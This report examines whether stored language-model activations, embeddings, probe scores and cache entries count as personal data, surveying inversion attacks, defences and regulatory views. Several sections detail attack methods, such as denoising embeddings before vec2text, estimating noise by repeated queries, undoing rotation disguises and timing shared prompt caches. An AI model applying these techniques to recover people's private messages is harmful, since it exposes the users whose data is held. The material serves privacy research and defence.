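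If a probe gives a score at each token, an attacker with the model and the probe could test candidate tokens against those scores, much as SipIt tests them against hidden states. Many candidates would give nearly the same score, so the number of possible texts would grow quickly, although the attacker could use a language model to rank them by plausibility. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would probably work far less well than an attack on hidden states.

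A long series of scores tied to an account reveals more than any single score. Suppose someone sends ten messages a day for a year, and the provider keeps 3,650 timestamped scores from a self-harm probe. The scores stay below 0.1 until March, then rise above 0.7 on nine nights between two and four in the morning, and fall again in April. Even without the messages, these scores suggest that the person had a mental health crisis that began in March and ended in April, and that they weren't sleeping.

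A series of scores can also be more reliable than a single score. If the probe's errors are independent, averaging 100 scores cuts the random error to a tenth. But averaging doesn't remove errors with a common cause. A nurse who asks about overdoses on every shift might get high scores all year, and her account would hold a long, consistent record that wrongly marks her as in crisis.

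## Can noise, compression or aggregation prevent recovery?

A company can make activations less revealing before storing them by adding random noise, keeping fewer numbers or merging many people's records into totals, and it can encrypt the result. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards against inversion attacks but only assume that others help. Many of the tests used an existing attack tool, which someone who knows about the safeguard can often adapt to get around it.

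### Noise on embeddings

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to every entry of an embedding. With Gaussian noise, these numbers follow a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, sets the strength of the noise. Morris and colleagues tested this defence against vec2text, their method for reconstructing a text from its embedding. At σ = 0.01, search quality fell by 2% on average across 15 tasks, while the reconstructions' BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences they share with the original texts, fell to 13% of its value without noise. However, Morris and colleagues noted that an attacker might recover more by training on noisy embeddings.

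Differential privacy gives noise a formal guarantee. A random procedure M satisfies it if, for any two texts x and x′ and any set O of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in O] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in O]$$

With a small ε, an observer can learn little from the output about which text went in. At ε = 0.1, for example, no output is more than about 1.1 times as likely for one text as for another. Because this must hold even for completely different texts, it requires so much noise that the embedding loses most of its usefulness. Researchers therefore often multiply ε by the distance between the two embeddings, which relaxes the guarantee for texts that are far apart. With ε = 10 and a distance of 1, an output can be up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely for one text as for the other. This bound guarantees very little protection, so researchers have to test whether the noise prevents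 recovery.

In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) use this relaxed version but aim the noise at one kind of information, such as diseases. They take sentences that mention a disease, make copies without the disease words, and train a classifier to tell the two sets apart using as few entries of the embedding as possible. They then add more noise to the entries the classifier relies on and less to the others. The table compares this with ordinary noise on a test of sentence similarity. Leakage is the share of sensitive words that vec2text recovers.

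| ε | Leakage, ordinary noise | Leakage, concept-aware | Usefulness, ordinary noise | Usefulness, concept-aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 7% | 4% | 29% | 34% |
| 10 | 22% | 19% | 61% | 65% |
| 20 | 38% | 37% | 72% | 73% |
| No noise | 60% | 60% | 74% | 74% |

Aiming the noise at sensitive words reduces leakage, but vec2text still recovers more than a third of those words at the setting that keeps nearly all of the embeddings' usefulness. On hospital notes at ε = 10, this concept-aware noise cut the leakage of diseases from 70% to 18%, while ordinary noise cut it to 23%. The method also mainly protects the concepts the user names. When Tsai and colleagues aimed the noise at days of the week, leakage of those words fell by 76%, but leakage of unrelated words fell by only 12%.

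None of the three attacks tested has a step for removing noise. Song and Raghunathan's older method, which guesses words without their order, still found 30% of the sensitive words at ε = 10. Vec2text found 19%, although it is stronger on clean embeddings. Tsai and colleagues warn that their defence could create a false sense of security.

Another approach is to train a network to set the noise. *TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) rewards the network for staying close to the original embedding, for lowering the score of a classifier that detects personal information, and for moving towards the average of a group of other embeddings. Vec2text exactly reconstructed between 32% and 84% of the sentences in four datasets without protection, and almost none with TextCrafter. Classification accuracy fell from between 86% and 98.5% to between 74.5% and 79%. Gaussian noise that blocked vec2text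 about as well reduced accuracy to between 63% and 73%. Search accuracy might fall further, because finding one document among thousands takes more detail than sorting sentences into a few categories.

### Removing the noise first

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) showed that vec2text fails on noisy embeddings for a fixable reason. Vec2text improves a guess by comparing its embedding with the stored one. If the attacker can only query a service that adds noise to every embedding, both embeddings are noisy. With 768 entries and σ = 0.01, the two are about 0.39 apart even when the guess is exactly right, so vec2text responds to noise instead of errors in the guess.

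Their attack cleans both embeddings before comparing them. The difficulty is that the attacker never sees a clean embedding to learn from. Wang and colleagues get around this with a formula from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate. Let y be a noisy embedding with d entries and h(y) the denoiser's output. Training minimises

$$\|h(y) - y\|^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{div}\,h(y) - d\sigma^2$$

where div h(y) measures how closely the output follows small changes in the input. On average, this quantity equals the squared distance between h(y) and the clean embedding, although the clean embedding appears nowhere in it. A denoiser that simply copies its input shows why this works. The first term is then zero and div h(y) is d, which leaves dσ², exactly the average squared length of the noise it failed to remove.

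The attacker needs to know σ, but can estimate it to within about 1% by submitting the same text ten times and measuring how much the answers vary.

On texts cut to 32 tokens, vec2text trained on noisy embeddings had a BLEU score of 0.19 and the new attack scored 0.49, compared with 0.63 for vec2text on clean embeddings. Results on medical exam questions were similar, at 0.17 and 0.49. On news articles, which were longer, the new attack scored only 0.08, but even clean embeddings gave 0.10. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.02 lowered the new attack's score on the 32-token texts from 0.49 to 0.40.

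Many real attackers would have an easier time, because anyone who knows that a database uses a public embedding model can compute as many clean embeddings as they like and train a denoiser on matched pairs of clean and noisy embeddings. But Wang and colleagues tested only plain Gaussian noise, so it's unknown how well TextCrafter or concept-aware noise would hold up against a denoiser designed for them.

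Noise that seemed sufficient in 2023 therefore gave much less protection by 2026, and a company can't add more noise to a copy that someone has already stolen. In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB cautions that "noisy data may leak information in unexpected ways" and recommends safety margins to allow for improvements in others' capabilities.

### Noise on hidden states

Most tests of noise on hidden states concern split inference, in which a user's device runs the first layers of a model and sends the hidden states to a server that runs the rest. Noise can badly degrade the model's output in this setup because the remaining layers have to work with the altered hidden states. According to *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), noise strong enough to hide the words usually makes the model produce gibberish.

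Dong and colleagues measured this on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. They judged usefulness by the model's score on a multiple-choice exam, where guessing gives about 25%, and attacked with their trained translator from hidden states to text. Noise calibrated for differential privacy at ε = 5,000 lowered the exam score slightly and did not weaken the attack. The formal guarantee was also meaningless, because an ε of 5,000 allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of e⁵⁰⁰⁰ between inputs. When they added noise to the model's input vectors instead, the exam score dropped below 40% while the attack was almost unaffected. Enough noise to stop the attack reduced the exam score to the level of guessing. However, their other main attack, which adjusts candidate inputs until the hidden states match, recovered nothing meaningful at any of the differential privacy settings they tried.

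In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan and Wang (2026) found the same conflict in the early layers of smaller models. When they added enough noise to garble their reconstruction of a question about why people enjoy being scared, the model replied with a passage about whether an investment would be profitable. They also ran SipIt, the token-by-token search, on noisy states from Qwen3-8B. It still recovered 91% of tokens, compared with nearly 100% without noise, although the prompts were only a few tokens long.

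*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) reports the broadest search for a workable compromise between privacy and usefulness. Bell tried 1,536 combinations of model, layer and Gaussian noise, including noise that was stronger in some directions than in others. A combination counted as moderately useful if the model's top prediction stayed the same at least half the time, and as moderately private if an attacker who knew the noise settings picked the right prompt from about 50,000 candidates no more than half the time. No combination met both conditions.

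Bell also proved a limit on what such noise can do. Let Σ describe how much noise goes in each direction, F how sensitive the model's predictions are in each direction, and K how much damage to the predictions the holder accepts. For a hidden state with d entries, there is always some change Δ, with an effect on the predictions no larger than a chosen limit ρ², for which

$$\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta \;\geq\; \frac{\rho^2 d}{2K}$$

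The left side measures how far the change stands out from the noise. The limit exists because the holder has to spread a fixed amount of noise over d directions, so at least one direction gets no more than 1/d of it. Wide models therefore always have a direction with little noise. Bell points out that Δ need not be the difference between two real prompts, so the proof doesn't by itself explain why all 1,536 combinations failed.

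Testing against only a simple attacker can greatly overstate the protection from noise in well-chosen directions. On Mistral-7B, one of Bell's designs cut a simple attacker's success rate to 7%, while other kinds of noise that did the same damage to the model left the rate at 93% to 95%. An attacker who knew which directions carried the noise ignored them and succeeded every time. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports a similar failure in a defence trained against one attacker. That attacker recovered only about 50% of tokens, but a new attacker trained afterwards recovered more than 85% from the same protected states.

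Bell proposes redesigning the model so that its predictions depend on only a narrow part of the hidden state, which allows noise to be added to the rest. In small models, this typically lowered the probability given to the correct next token by a factor of five to six, which is far too much for a commercial product.

All of these studies measured usefulness by running the rest of the model on the noisy states, which a team that stores states only to train a probe doesn't need to do. If the noise is independent for each token, a probe that averages over 1,000 tokens reduces it about 32-fold. The team might therefore be able to use much stronger noise than these results suggest, but it would have to test that against an attacker who adapts to the noise.

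### Storing less

A holder can also round the numbers. Seputis and Langerak reduced each entry of an embedding to 8 bits, or 256 possible values. Search quality hardly changed, but vec2text's BLEU score fell sharply. They warn that an attacker could recover some of the lost accuracy by training on rounded embeddings. A rounded embedding with 768 entries can still hold 6,144 bits, far more than the roughly 500 needed to specify 32 tokens. In von Strauss's tests, hidden states stayed distinct after 8-bit rounding, which suggests that the information survives but not that an attack would succeed.

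Keeping one hidden state per text instead of one per token removes much more information. Bell trained a decoder for each case on GPT-2. The decoder given a state for each of 32 tokens recovered 94% of passages exactly, while the one given only the last state recovered none and got 8% of the tokens right. Other methods do better with a single state. Zhao and colleagues recovered about half the words of 16-token passages. Reducing a text to a single vector doesn't guarantee safety, since vec2text accurately inverts embeddings that are averages over tokens. Those embeddings come from models trained to summarise short texts, so averages of a chatbot's hidden states may be harder to invert, but that is mostly an assumption.

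Fan and Wang ran the closest test of keeping only the strongest features, though they used hidden-state entries instead of features. They set the smallest entries to zero and measured what share of the tokens in medical consultations they could still recover.

| Entries set to zero | Qwen3-0.6B | Falcon3-1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 91% | 91% |
| 70% | 73% | 86% |
| 90% | 29% | 34% |

SAE features are already far sparser than this, but each one carries more meaning than a single entry, so these percentages don't transfer to feature logs. For a very short log, counting gives a firmer answer. There are about 2¹²⁸ ways to choose ten features out of 32,768, so a list of the ten strongest features in a conversation, without their strengths, holds at most about 128 bits. That is enough to specify seven tokens of ordinary text, and too little to rebuild a long conversation word for word. The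 list can still reveal a sensitive topic, because a single feature such as "Pregnancy and prenatal care" could be one of the ten.

Storing only a probe score should remove even more of the wording, although this is untested, but it keeps the judgement about the message.

### Counting features over many users

A provider could count how many users had each feature active in a given week instead of keeping records about individuals. Someone who learns that 412 out of 90,000 users triggered a pregnancy feature can infer practically nothing about any one of them. Individuals are easier to identify when the group is small. Suppose the employer of the pregnant warehouse worker from the previous section receives weekly counts for each depot. If the pregnancy feature was active for one of the six people at the Leeds depot, her manager may well guess who it was.

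A minimum group size, such as withholding every count below ten, deals with the obvious cases, but it doesn't help if someone can subtract one total from another. If the feature was active for 12 people at the depot and for 11 people there outside the night shift, both counts pass the minimum, but subtracting one from the other shows that exactly one night worker triggered it.

Aggregate results from a large group can also reveal information about each member if everyone answered similarly. In an EDPB example, a manager sees only how many team members chose each answer in a staff survey. If the whole team took part and nobody rated the company culture above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that every member is critical of it. A minimum group size wouldn't prevent this, because the manager could infer the same thing about a team of fifty.

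Differential privacy works much better on counts than on individual embeddings. One person can change a count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the provider needs to add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. That noise barely affects a count of 412 but makes it hard to tell whether a count was 0 or 1. It also helps protect against someone subtracting a total that excludes a person from one that includes them, because both totals are uncertain.

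Feature logs are hard to protect with noise because one person affects many counts at once. If a week of someone's conversations activates 1,000 different features, the noise must cover all 1,000 changes together, and its standard deviation on each count rises to about 1,400. This makes the count of 412 useless. The provider could reduce the standard deviation to about 14 by counting at most ten features per user. Publishing every week also weakens the guarantee. In the worst case, 52 reports at ε = 1 give the same guarantee as one report at ε = 52, which is hardly any.

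### Encryption and access control

Encryption makes a record unreadable without the key, but anyone who has the key can recover all of the information. The EDPB distinguishes encryption from anonymisation because encryption is "by its very nature, intended to be reversible". It can still support anonymisation with respect to outsiders, provided they couldn't obtain the key or break the cipher by means reasonably likely to be used.

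The draft treats access limits similarly. They affect who is likely to get at the data, but they aren't enough by themselves to make it anonymous.

Ordinary encryption is awkward for a search database, which has to compare embeddings constantly. Some designs instead disguise the embeddings, for example by rotating them all in the same secret way. This preserves every distance and angle, so search works as usual. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) tested this on 500 embeddings that a database had marked as deleted but not physically erased. Vec2text's reconstructions had a word-overlap score of 0.07 on the rotated embeddings and 0.22 after the researchers undid the rotation with the key, about the same as for embeddings that had never been protected. All these scores are low, so the test is better evidence of the rotation's effect than of how much text an attacker would get. The key has to stay on the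 server for search to work, so a thief who gets into the server may take both the key and the embeddings.

A thief without the key might also succeed. Without it, a rotated database looks like the output of an unknown embedding model, and vec2vec was designed to translate such embeddings into those of a known model, given enough of them. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes another disguise, which multiplies all embeddings by a secret number. This changes their length but not their direction, so an attacker could probably undo it by rescaling each embedding to length 1.

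*Ghost Vectors* recommends real encryption with keys that the holder regularly replaces and destroys. Once every copy of a key is gone, even the holder can't read the old records, so destroying keys is also a way to delete data. For data in use, Dong and colleagues suggest confidential computing, in which special hardware decrypts data only inside a protected area of the processor. They consider homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, still too slow for language models.

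### Why useful records stay revealing

A search engine has to place a note about multiple sclerosis near a question about the same disease. Jha and colleagues relied on this closeness to match patient records with diseases, so noise that prevents their method from working also prevents the search from working.

The overlap is only partial, however. Search by topic doesn't need a patient's exact phone number or the order of her words, and noise or rounding can remove some of that detail with little effect on the search. Concept-aware noise uses this difference, but it offers little protection when a clinic needs to search by the same diseases it wants to hide.

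A holder that knows in advance what to detect can store even less by keeping only a probe's score and discarding the thousands of numbers used to compute it. But a safety team that wants to train detectors for kinds of misuse nobody has thought of yet can't tell which numbers it will need. It therefore has a reason to keep them all at full precision, which is the form from which an attacker can recover the most.

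## How have regulators, courts and AI providers treated information stored as numbers?

No court or data protection authority appears to have published a ruling on whether stored activations or feature logs are personal data. The published disputes concern other numbers computed from people's information: the weights of trained models, templates of faces and fingerprints, and email addresses scrambled into hashes. AI providers have had to address the question without a ruling, because some customers rely on a promise of "zero data retention" and want to know whether a cache of numbers breaks it.

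### The dispute over model weights

*Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) argued that some trained models are personal data. Its evidence came from attacks on models older than today's chatbots. In a model inversion attack, someone who already has some information about certain people uses a model trained on their data to infer more about them. Researchers had recovered patients' genetic markers this way from models that choose doses of a blood thinner. Others had reconstructed faces from facial recognition systems well enough for skilled crowdworkers to pick the right person out of a line-up 95% of the time.

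Veale and colleagues compared such a model to pseudonymised data, with the model as the coded records and the attacker's file as the key. On this view, a company that has both holds personal data in the model as well as in the file. They thought *Breyer*, the case about IP addresses, could extend this to a company that has only the model. That argument is weaker after *EDPS v SRB*, in which the CJEU held that pseudonymised data aren't automatically personal for everyone.

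They also had doubts about their own argument. They knew of no such attack outside research, and they called it "disconnected and arbitrary" for people's rights to depend on a security vulnerability. If a company fixes the flaw, the people in the training data lose any right to find out where the model went, even though they may want to know just as much as before.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) took the opposite view of language models in July 2024, in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper and not a decision. A tokenizer cuts the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments describes anyone. Training then adjusts the weights so that, in certain contexts, "ller" is more likely to follow "Mü" than "he", which would form "Mühe", the German word for effort. HmbBfDI regards this as a pattern in the German language and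 not as information about a woman named Mia Müller. It calls the learned relationships "embeddings", but they are part of the model's weights, so the argument isn't about the embedding that a clinic computes from a patient's note.

HmbBfDI concluded that weights don't relate to any person because they lack a "targeted association" with one. The items in the CJEU's cases, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle numbers, each pointed to a particular person or to something that person owned. On HmbBfDI's view, weights aren't personal data however easily someone could identify a person, because the definition also requires that the information relate to that person.

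Language models sometimes repeat personal details from their training data. HmbBfDI replied that a model can produce a true sentence by coincidence, and that checking whether it did requires the training data. It added that extraction attacks take a lot of skill and money and may break German law, so they might not count as reasonably likely means. These arguments are stronger for outsiders than for the company that trained the model, which has the training data and can lawfully test its own system.

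HmbBfDI also rejected a comparison between weights and encrypted text, because encryption matches each plaintext to exactly one ciphertext and the right key restores the original in full, whereas no key restores a whole training set from a model. This argument is reasonable for weights, which blend a great many documents, but not for hidden states computed from a single message. Under HmbBfDI's position, people still have the right to see, correct and erase personal data in what they type into an AI system and in what it produces.

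### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB for a common position because the national authorities didn't have one. The EDPB replied on 17 December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It wrote that personal data from training may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects. It added that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection, for instance in a format that only machines can read.

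A model that a developer builds to give out personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous. For other models trained on personal data, two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

1. that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
2. that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

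This must hold for every person in the training data, against all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. An authority may ask for more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use. Passing tests against known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks. If the developer's documentation doesn't persuade the authority that the safeguards worked, the authority can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

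A legal commentary on LexBlog describes the EDPB's opinion as a rejection of the Hamburg thesis. The EDPB did reject the thesis's reasoning, because it looked at what someone could get out of a model rather than whether a single token describes anybody. But it also accepted that some models trained on personal data may be anonymous, and told authorities to decide case by case.

The two-part test covers people in the training data, not people who later use the model. In a passage more relevant to users, the EDPB said that the GDPR applies to any personal data a company collects while running a model, even if the company trained the model unlawfully and then made it anonymous. Records of conversations with a model are therefore not anonymous just because the model is.

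*Generative AI and the EUDPR*, which the EDPS revised on 28 October 2025, applies the same test to models that EU institutions use. It also lists prompts and outputs among the places where personal data may occur. If a supplier claims that its system processes no personal data, the EDPS tells institutions to ask which specific controls guarantee this.

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, make a fuller case that models can be personal data. They respond to HmbBfDI and to the Danish authority, which had compared a model to a statistical report. They point out that a JPEG file is also unreadable until software decodes it, yet it can still be personal data. They also argue that a language model, unlike a statistical report, will answer questions about a named person, and that partly wrong details can still identify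 someone.

Nolte and colleagues also experimented on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They edited its weights so that it completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Macron" instead of "Trump", and took this as evidence that the weights store personal data. When they asked about the president in a different way, the model still answered "Trump". The experiment shows that changing the weights can alter one answer about an extremely famous man. They chose him to avoid exposing anyone less well known, but the result is weak evidence about a private person whose name appears once in the training data. Nolte and colleagues also read the EDPB's opinion as implying that most models are personal data, which goes further than the EDPB did.

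The question remains open. *Beyond Disclosure* finds no direct answer in existing law on how to classify information held in weights.

### Face templates and hashed identifiers

A face recognition system finds the face in a photo, adjusts it to a standard position and size, and runs it through a neural network that outputs a vector, often of 128 or 512 numbers, called a template. Training makes templates from photos of the same person close together and those from photos of different people far apart, so the system can compare two photos by measuring the distance between their templates. A fingerprint template is usually a list of the points where ridges end or split, with the position and angle of each.

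Face templates are almost certainly personal data under European law, even though a template may be just 512 decimals that nobody could recognise as a face. The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data "resulting from specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, which allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Biometric data are also special-category data if they are processed to identify someone uniquely. These rules apply whether or not anyone could turn the template back into a photo.

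The American company Clearview AI collected billions of photos from the internet and converted the faces into unique biometric codes. In January 2021 Hamburg's data protection authority announced that it would order Clearview to delete the hash value the company had computed from the face of Matthias Marx, a Hamburg man who had complained. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million.

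Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) treated the numbers Clearview computed for Marx as personal data in 2021, but in 2024 it treated a language model's weights as not personal. The two positions are compatible because Clearview computed its numbers to distinguish Marx from everyone else, and developers don't train language models for that purpose.

Purpose also limits the special rules on biometric data. The EDPB's guidelines on video surveillance give the example of a shop whose cameras estimate customers' age and sex to choose advertisements. If the system doesn't create templates to identify individuals, the special rules on biometric data don't apply. Most SAE features are therefore closer to these estimates than to a face template. The estimates may still be ordinary personal data, and stricter rules may apply for another reason, such as an inference about health.

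A hash function turns an input of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. The same email address always gives the same hash, a small change to the address gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to run the function backwards. Companies often exchange hashed email addresses to find the customers they have in common without showing each other their full lists.

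An attacker can still recover a hashed phone number without reversing the hash function. There are ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, and a modern graphics card can compute billions of hashes per second, so the attacker can hash them all within seconds and look for a match, much as SipIt tries candidate tokens against a hidden state. In their 2014 opinion on anonymisation, the EU's data protection authorities pointed to this kind of guessing and classified hashing as pseudonymisation. Mixing a secret key into the input stops outsiders from guessing, but whoever holds the key can still do it.

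A hash can also link records without anyone reversing it. If a pharmacy and a social network hash the same address with the same function, they get the same number and can combine what they know about the address's owner.

### American and British rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mostly relies on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In a July 2024 post titled "No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous", FTC staff warned companies not to call hashed data anonymous, because a hash can still be used to track a person across services.

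The FTC had already applied this view to BetterHelp, an online therapy company, in 2023. BetterHelp had uploaded its users' hashed email addresses to Facebook, which could match them to its own accounts and learn who had sought therapy. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp knew this. The company settled for $7.8 million, so no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning about hashes.

American health law has more detailed rules, but they bind only certain organisations, such as hospitals and insurers. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes two ways to exempt a record from them. The holder can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, biometric identifiers and any other unique identifying code, provided it doesn't know that the rest could identify someone. Alternatively, a statistical expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small. The first method suits records with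 separate fields. An embedding of a patient's note has no name field to delete, so a hospital would have to remove the identifiers from the text before computing the embedding, or seek an expert's certification.

California's legislature has come closest to writing a rule for information stored as numbers. AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the state's consumer privacy law that took effect on 1 January 2025, provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". Its examples include compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The list isn't exhaustive, so activations could qualify even though it doesn't mention them. Whatever its format, information counts as personal only if it is reasonably capable of being linked to a particular consumer or household.

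California law also covers inferences that a business draws to build a profile of a consumer, for example about their psychological tendencies or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that this includes inferences a business generates internally. The law exempts data that nobody can reasonably use to infer anything about a particular consumer, but only if, as Rijo explains, the holder takes reasonable measures to prevent anyone from associating the data with a consumer or household, publicly commits not to re-identify the data, and binds every recipient by contract to the same conditions.

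Like the CJEU, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) considers who holds the data. Its anonymisation guidance, finalised in 2025, suggests imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone but has no specialist knowledge. That test could understate the risk from hidden states, since such an intruder wouldn't normally know how to run an inversion attack. However, the ICO also tells organisations to consider more capable attackers if the data would attract them.

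The ICO accepts in its guidance on AI that a model can contain personal data by design or by accident. Its examples of models that do so by design include support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Veale and colleagues explain that such a model contains some of its training examples, which mark the boundary between categories. Anyone who receives the model therefore also receives, in numerical form, the records of the people in those examples.

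### What AI providers count as retained data

A provider's contract shows what the provider thinks it is keeping, though it doesn't determine whether a record is legally personal data. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, zero data retention keeps customer content out of the company's abuse monitoring logs and overrides any request to store a response. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to retain "prompts or model responses after a request is processed". Read literally, this wording doesn't cover a KV cache, which OpenAI describes as intermediate states and which lasts from minutes to hours. But Luo and colleagues recovered nearly complete prompts from caches of this kind.

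Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* uses a broader category, counting "inputs, outputs, and derived data" as customer data when it describes Google's automatic cache. Google keeps this cache in memory for at most 24 hours, doesn't share it between customers' projects and doesn't train models on it. A second kind of caching is on by default for supported models. When the memory is full, Google moves keys and values to durable storage, where they remain even if a machine loses power.

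Google, which also offers Anthropic's Claude models, gives hashes less protection. It stores hashes of prompts to recognise text that a customer has sent before, but according to Google Cloud's *Prompt caching*, its additional protections for customer data "don't apply to these hashes". To reverse a hash, an attacker would have to guess the whole prompt, which is very hard if the prompt is long and unusual but much easier if it is a standard form with one name filled in.

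Anthropic likewise allows for hashes under its zero data retention agreements. If a customer turns on prompt caching, Anthropic stores limited metadata and "non-text, hashed representations of prompts" for the cache duration the customer chose, which in 2025 was either five minutes or an hour.

OpenRouter's *Is implicit caching prompt retention?* shows that these definitions depend little on what a cache contains. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many model providers, never counts caching as retention if the customer asked for it, because the customer then knows about the storage. It finds automatic caching harder to classify. Yet the keys and values may be identical in both cases, and the patient or employee whose details are in the prompt usually has no say in either.

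Caches can also leak information to people who never read them. A provider answers faster when it has already cached the start of a prompt, and Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters from one account, then used a second account to send prompts with the same first 95% and timed the replies. They compared these times with those for random prompts that nobody had sent before.

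In September and October 2024, researchers detected caching at 8 of 17 AI providers. Seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers, so an attacker could in principle test whether someone else had recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model. Its chat model shared the cache only within an organisation. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them.

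Providers also have to decide whether the results of safety classifiers count as customer data. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for signs of misuse across several interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. A diagram reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI offers new privacy protection in zero data retention for its AI* (2026) shows the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more.

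OpenAI therefore treats receiving a classifier's result as different from retaining customer content, although a high-severity alert is still a judgement about whoever wrote the messages. The one exception to not retaining content is that OpenAI keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, even under zero data retention, so that staff can review and report them.

Anthropic has moved towards keeping more customer data. Organisations that had zero data retention must now turn retention on to use certain designated models. The retention period is 30 days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. For models still eligible for zero retention, Anthropic promises in *API and data retention* not to store customer data after the response "except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse".

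That exception is broad enough to include classifier results, and Anthropic confirmed on its help pages in 2025 that it kept such results even for customers with zero data retention. Under its general retention policy at the time, if a session was flagged for breaking the rules, Anthropic could keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

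## When are stored activations personal data, and for whom?

No court has ruled on stored activations, so a company that keeps them must apply the general test itself, asking whether a record relates to a person and whether anyone likely to have the record could identify that person. A company that runs the model and keeps a hidden state for every token almost always holds personal data. If it sends these files to someone else, their status for the recipient depends mainly on whether the recipient can get the model's weights and whether it works on the company's behalf.

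### The with-and-without comparison

Nobody can tell whom an array of numbers is about by looking at it, so the holder needs a way to check whether a conclusion about someone comes from the data. Ideally, the holder traces how it reached the conclusion. If the process is too opaque for that, the EDPB suggests producing the stored data twice, once from the full source and once from the source without that person's records.

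Take the woman who told a chatbot about her multiple sclerosis. Let D be all the conversations the provider received, D′ the same conversations without hers, and A the process that turns conversations into stored data. S is the statement that she has multiple sclerosis, and K is whatever else the holder knows. The holder compares two probabilities:

$$P(S \mid A(D),\,K) \quad \text{and} \quad P(S \mid A(D'),\,K)$$

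If a person's records make little difference to a conclusion about her, the conclusion comes from knowledge about people in general. If they make a large difference, the conclusion relies on them and the stored data relate to her.

Suppose the provider saves one file of hidden states per conversation, labelled with an account number. Leaving out her conversation removes her file and doesn't change the others, because the model computed each file from a single conversation. The provider can recover her message from her file and be nearly certain that she has the disease. Without the file, the provider knows only how common the disease is, which puts the probability that she has it well under 1%.

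The test of an Activation Oracle on patient notes comes close to this comparison. Given one hidden state per note, the oracle did far better on the patient's main complaint than guessing without the activation, but it almost never got the name right. So even a single hidden state can support conclusions about a person's illness that depend on their record.

Model weights are harder to test. If the woman's story had been on a web page in the training data, D′ would be the training set without that page, and A would be the whole training run. Nobody is going to retrain a large model for each person in the data. The two models would probably give the same answers about multiple sclerosis, and they would differ about her only if the original had memorised the page. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, note that some models keep little about individuals,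 much like a set of summary statistics, while others come closer to copying their training records.

Developers can approximate the comparison with membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data. Brännvall and colleagues show how easily such a test can miss leaks. If the test raises a false alarm for 0.1% of records, a developer that checks 1,000 training records should expect about one false alarm from a model that leaks nothing, so a few real leaks wouldn't stand out. The test also gets its statistical power from averaging over many records, so it is weak evidence about any one person. Once the developer deletes the training data, it can't repeat the comparison. The EDPB then allows the developer to argue that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge, but the developer has to demonstrate this.

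When a probe flags a new user, the score is about that user, but it doesn't show that the probe's weights contain anything about the people whose conversations trained it. The EDPB draws a similar distinction in an example where a bank's old loan records show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and the bank uses this to judge a new applicant. The judgement is personal data about the applicant, but it doesn't make the old records personal data.

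Data derived from someone's record is personal only if the holder can tell who that person is. If the woman's file had no account number, a holder who recovered her message would learn only that somebody received a diagnosis in March and hadn't told her employer.

### Seven cases

The table covers the case where the holder stores the numbers at full precision without added noise. "Firm" means the case law and the experiments clearly support the same answer. "Uncertain" means a plausible change in the facts, or a ruling on an open legal question, could reverse the answer.

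| Record and holder | Does it relate to a person? | Can the holder identify anyone? | Personal data for the holder? | How firm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider: hidden states under an account number | Yes | Yes, from the account | Yes | Firm |
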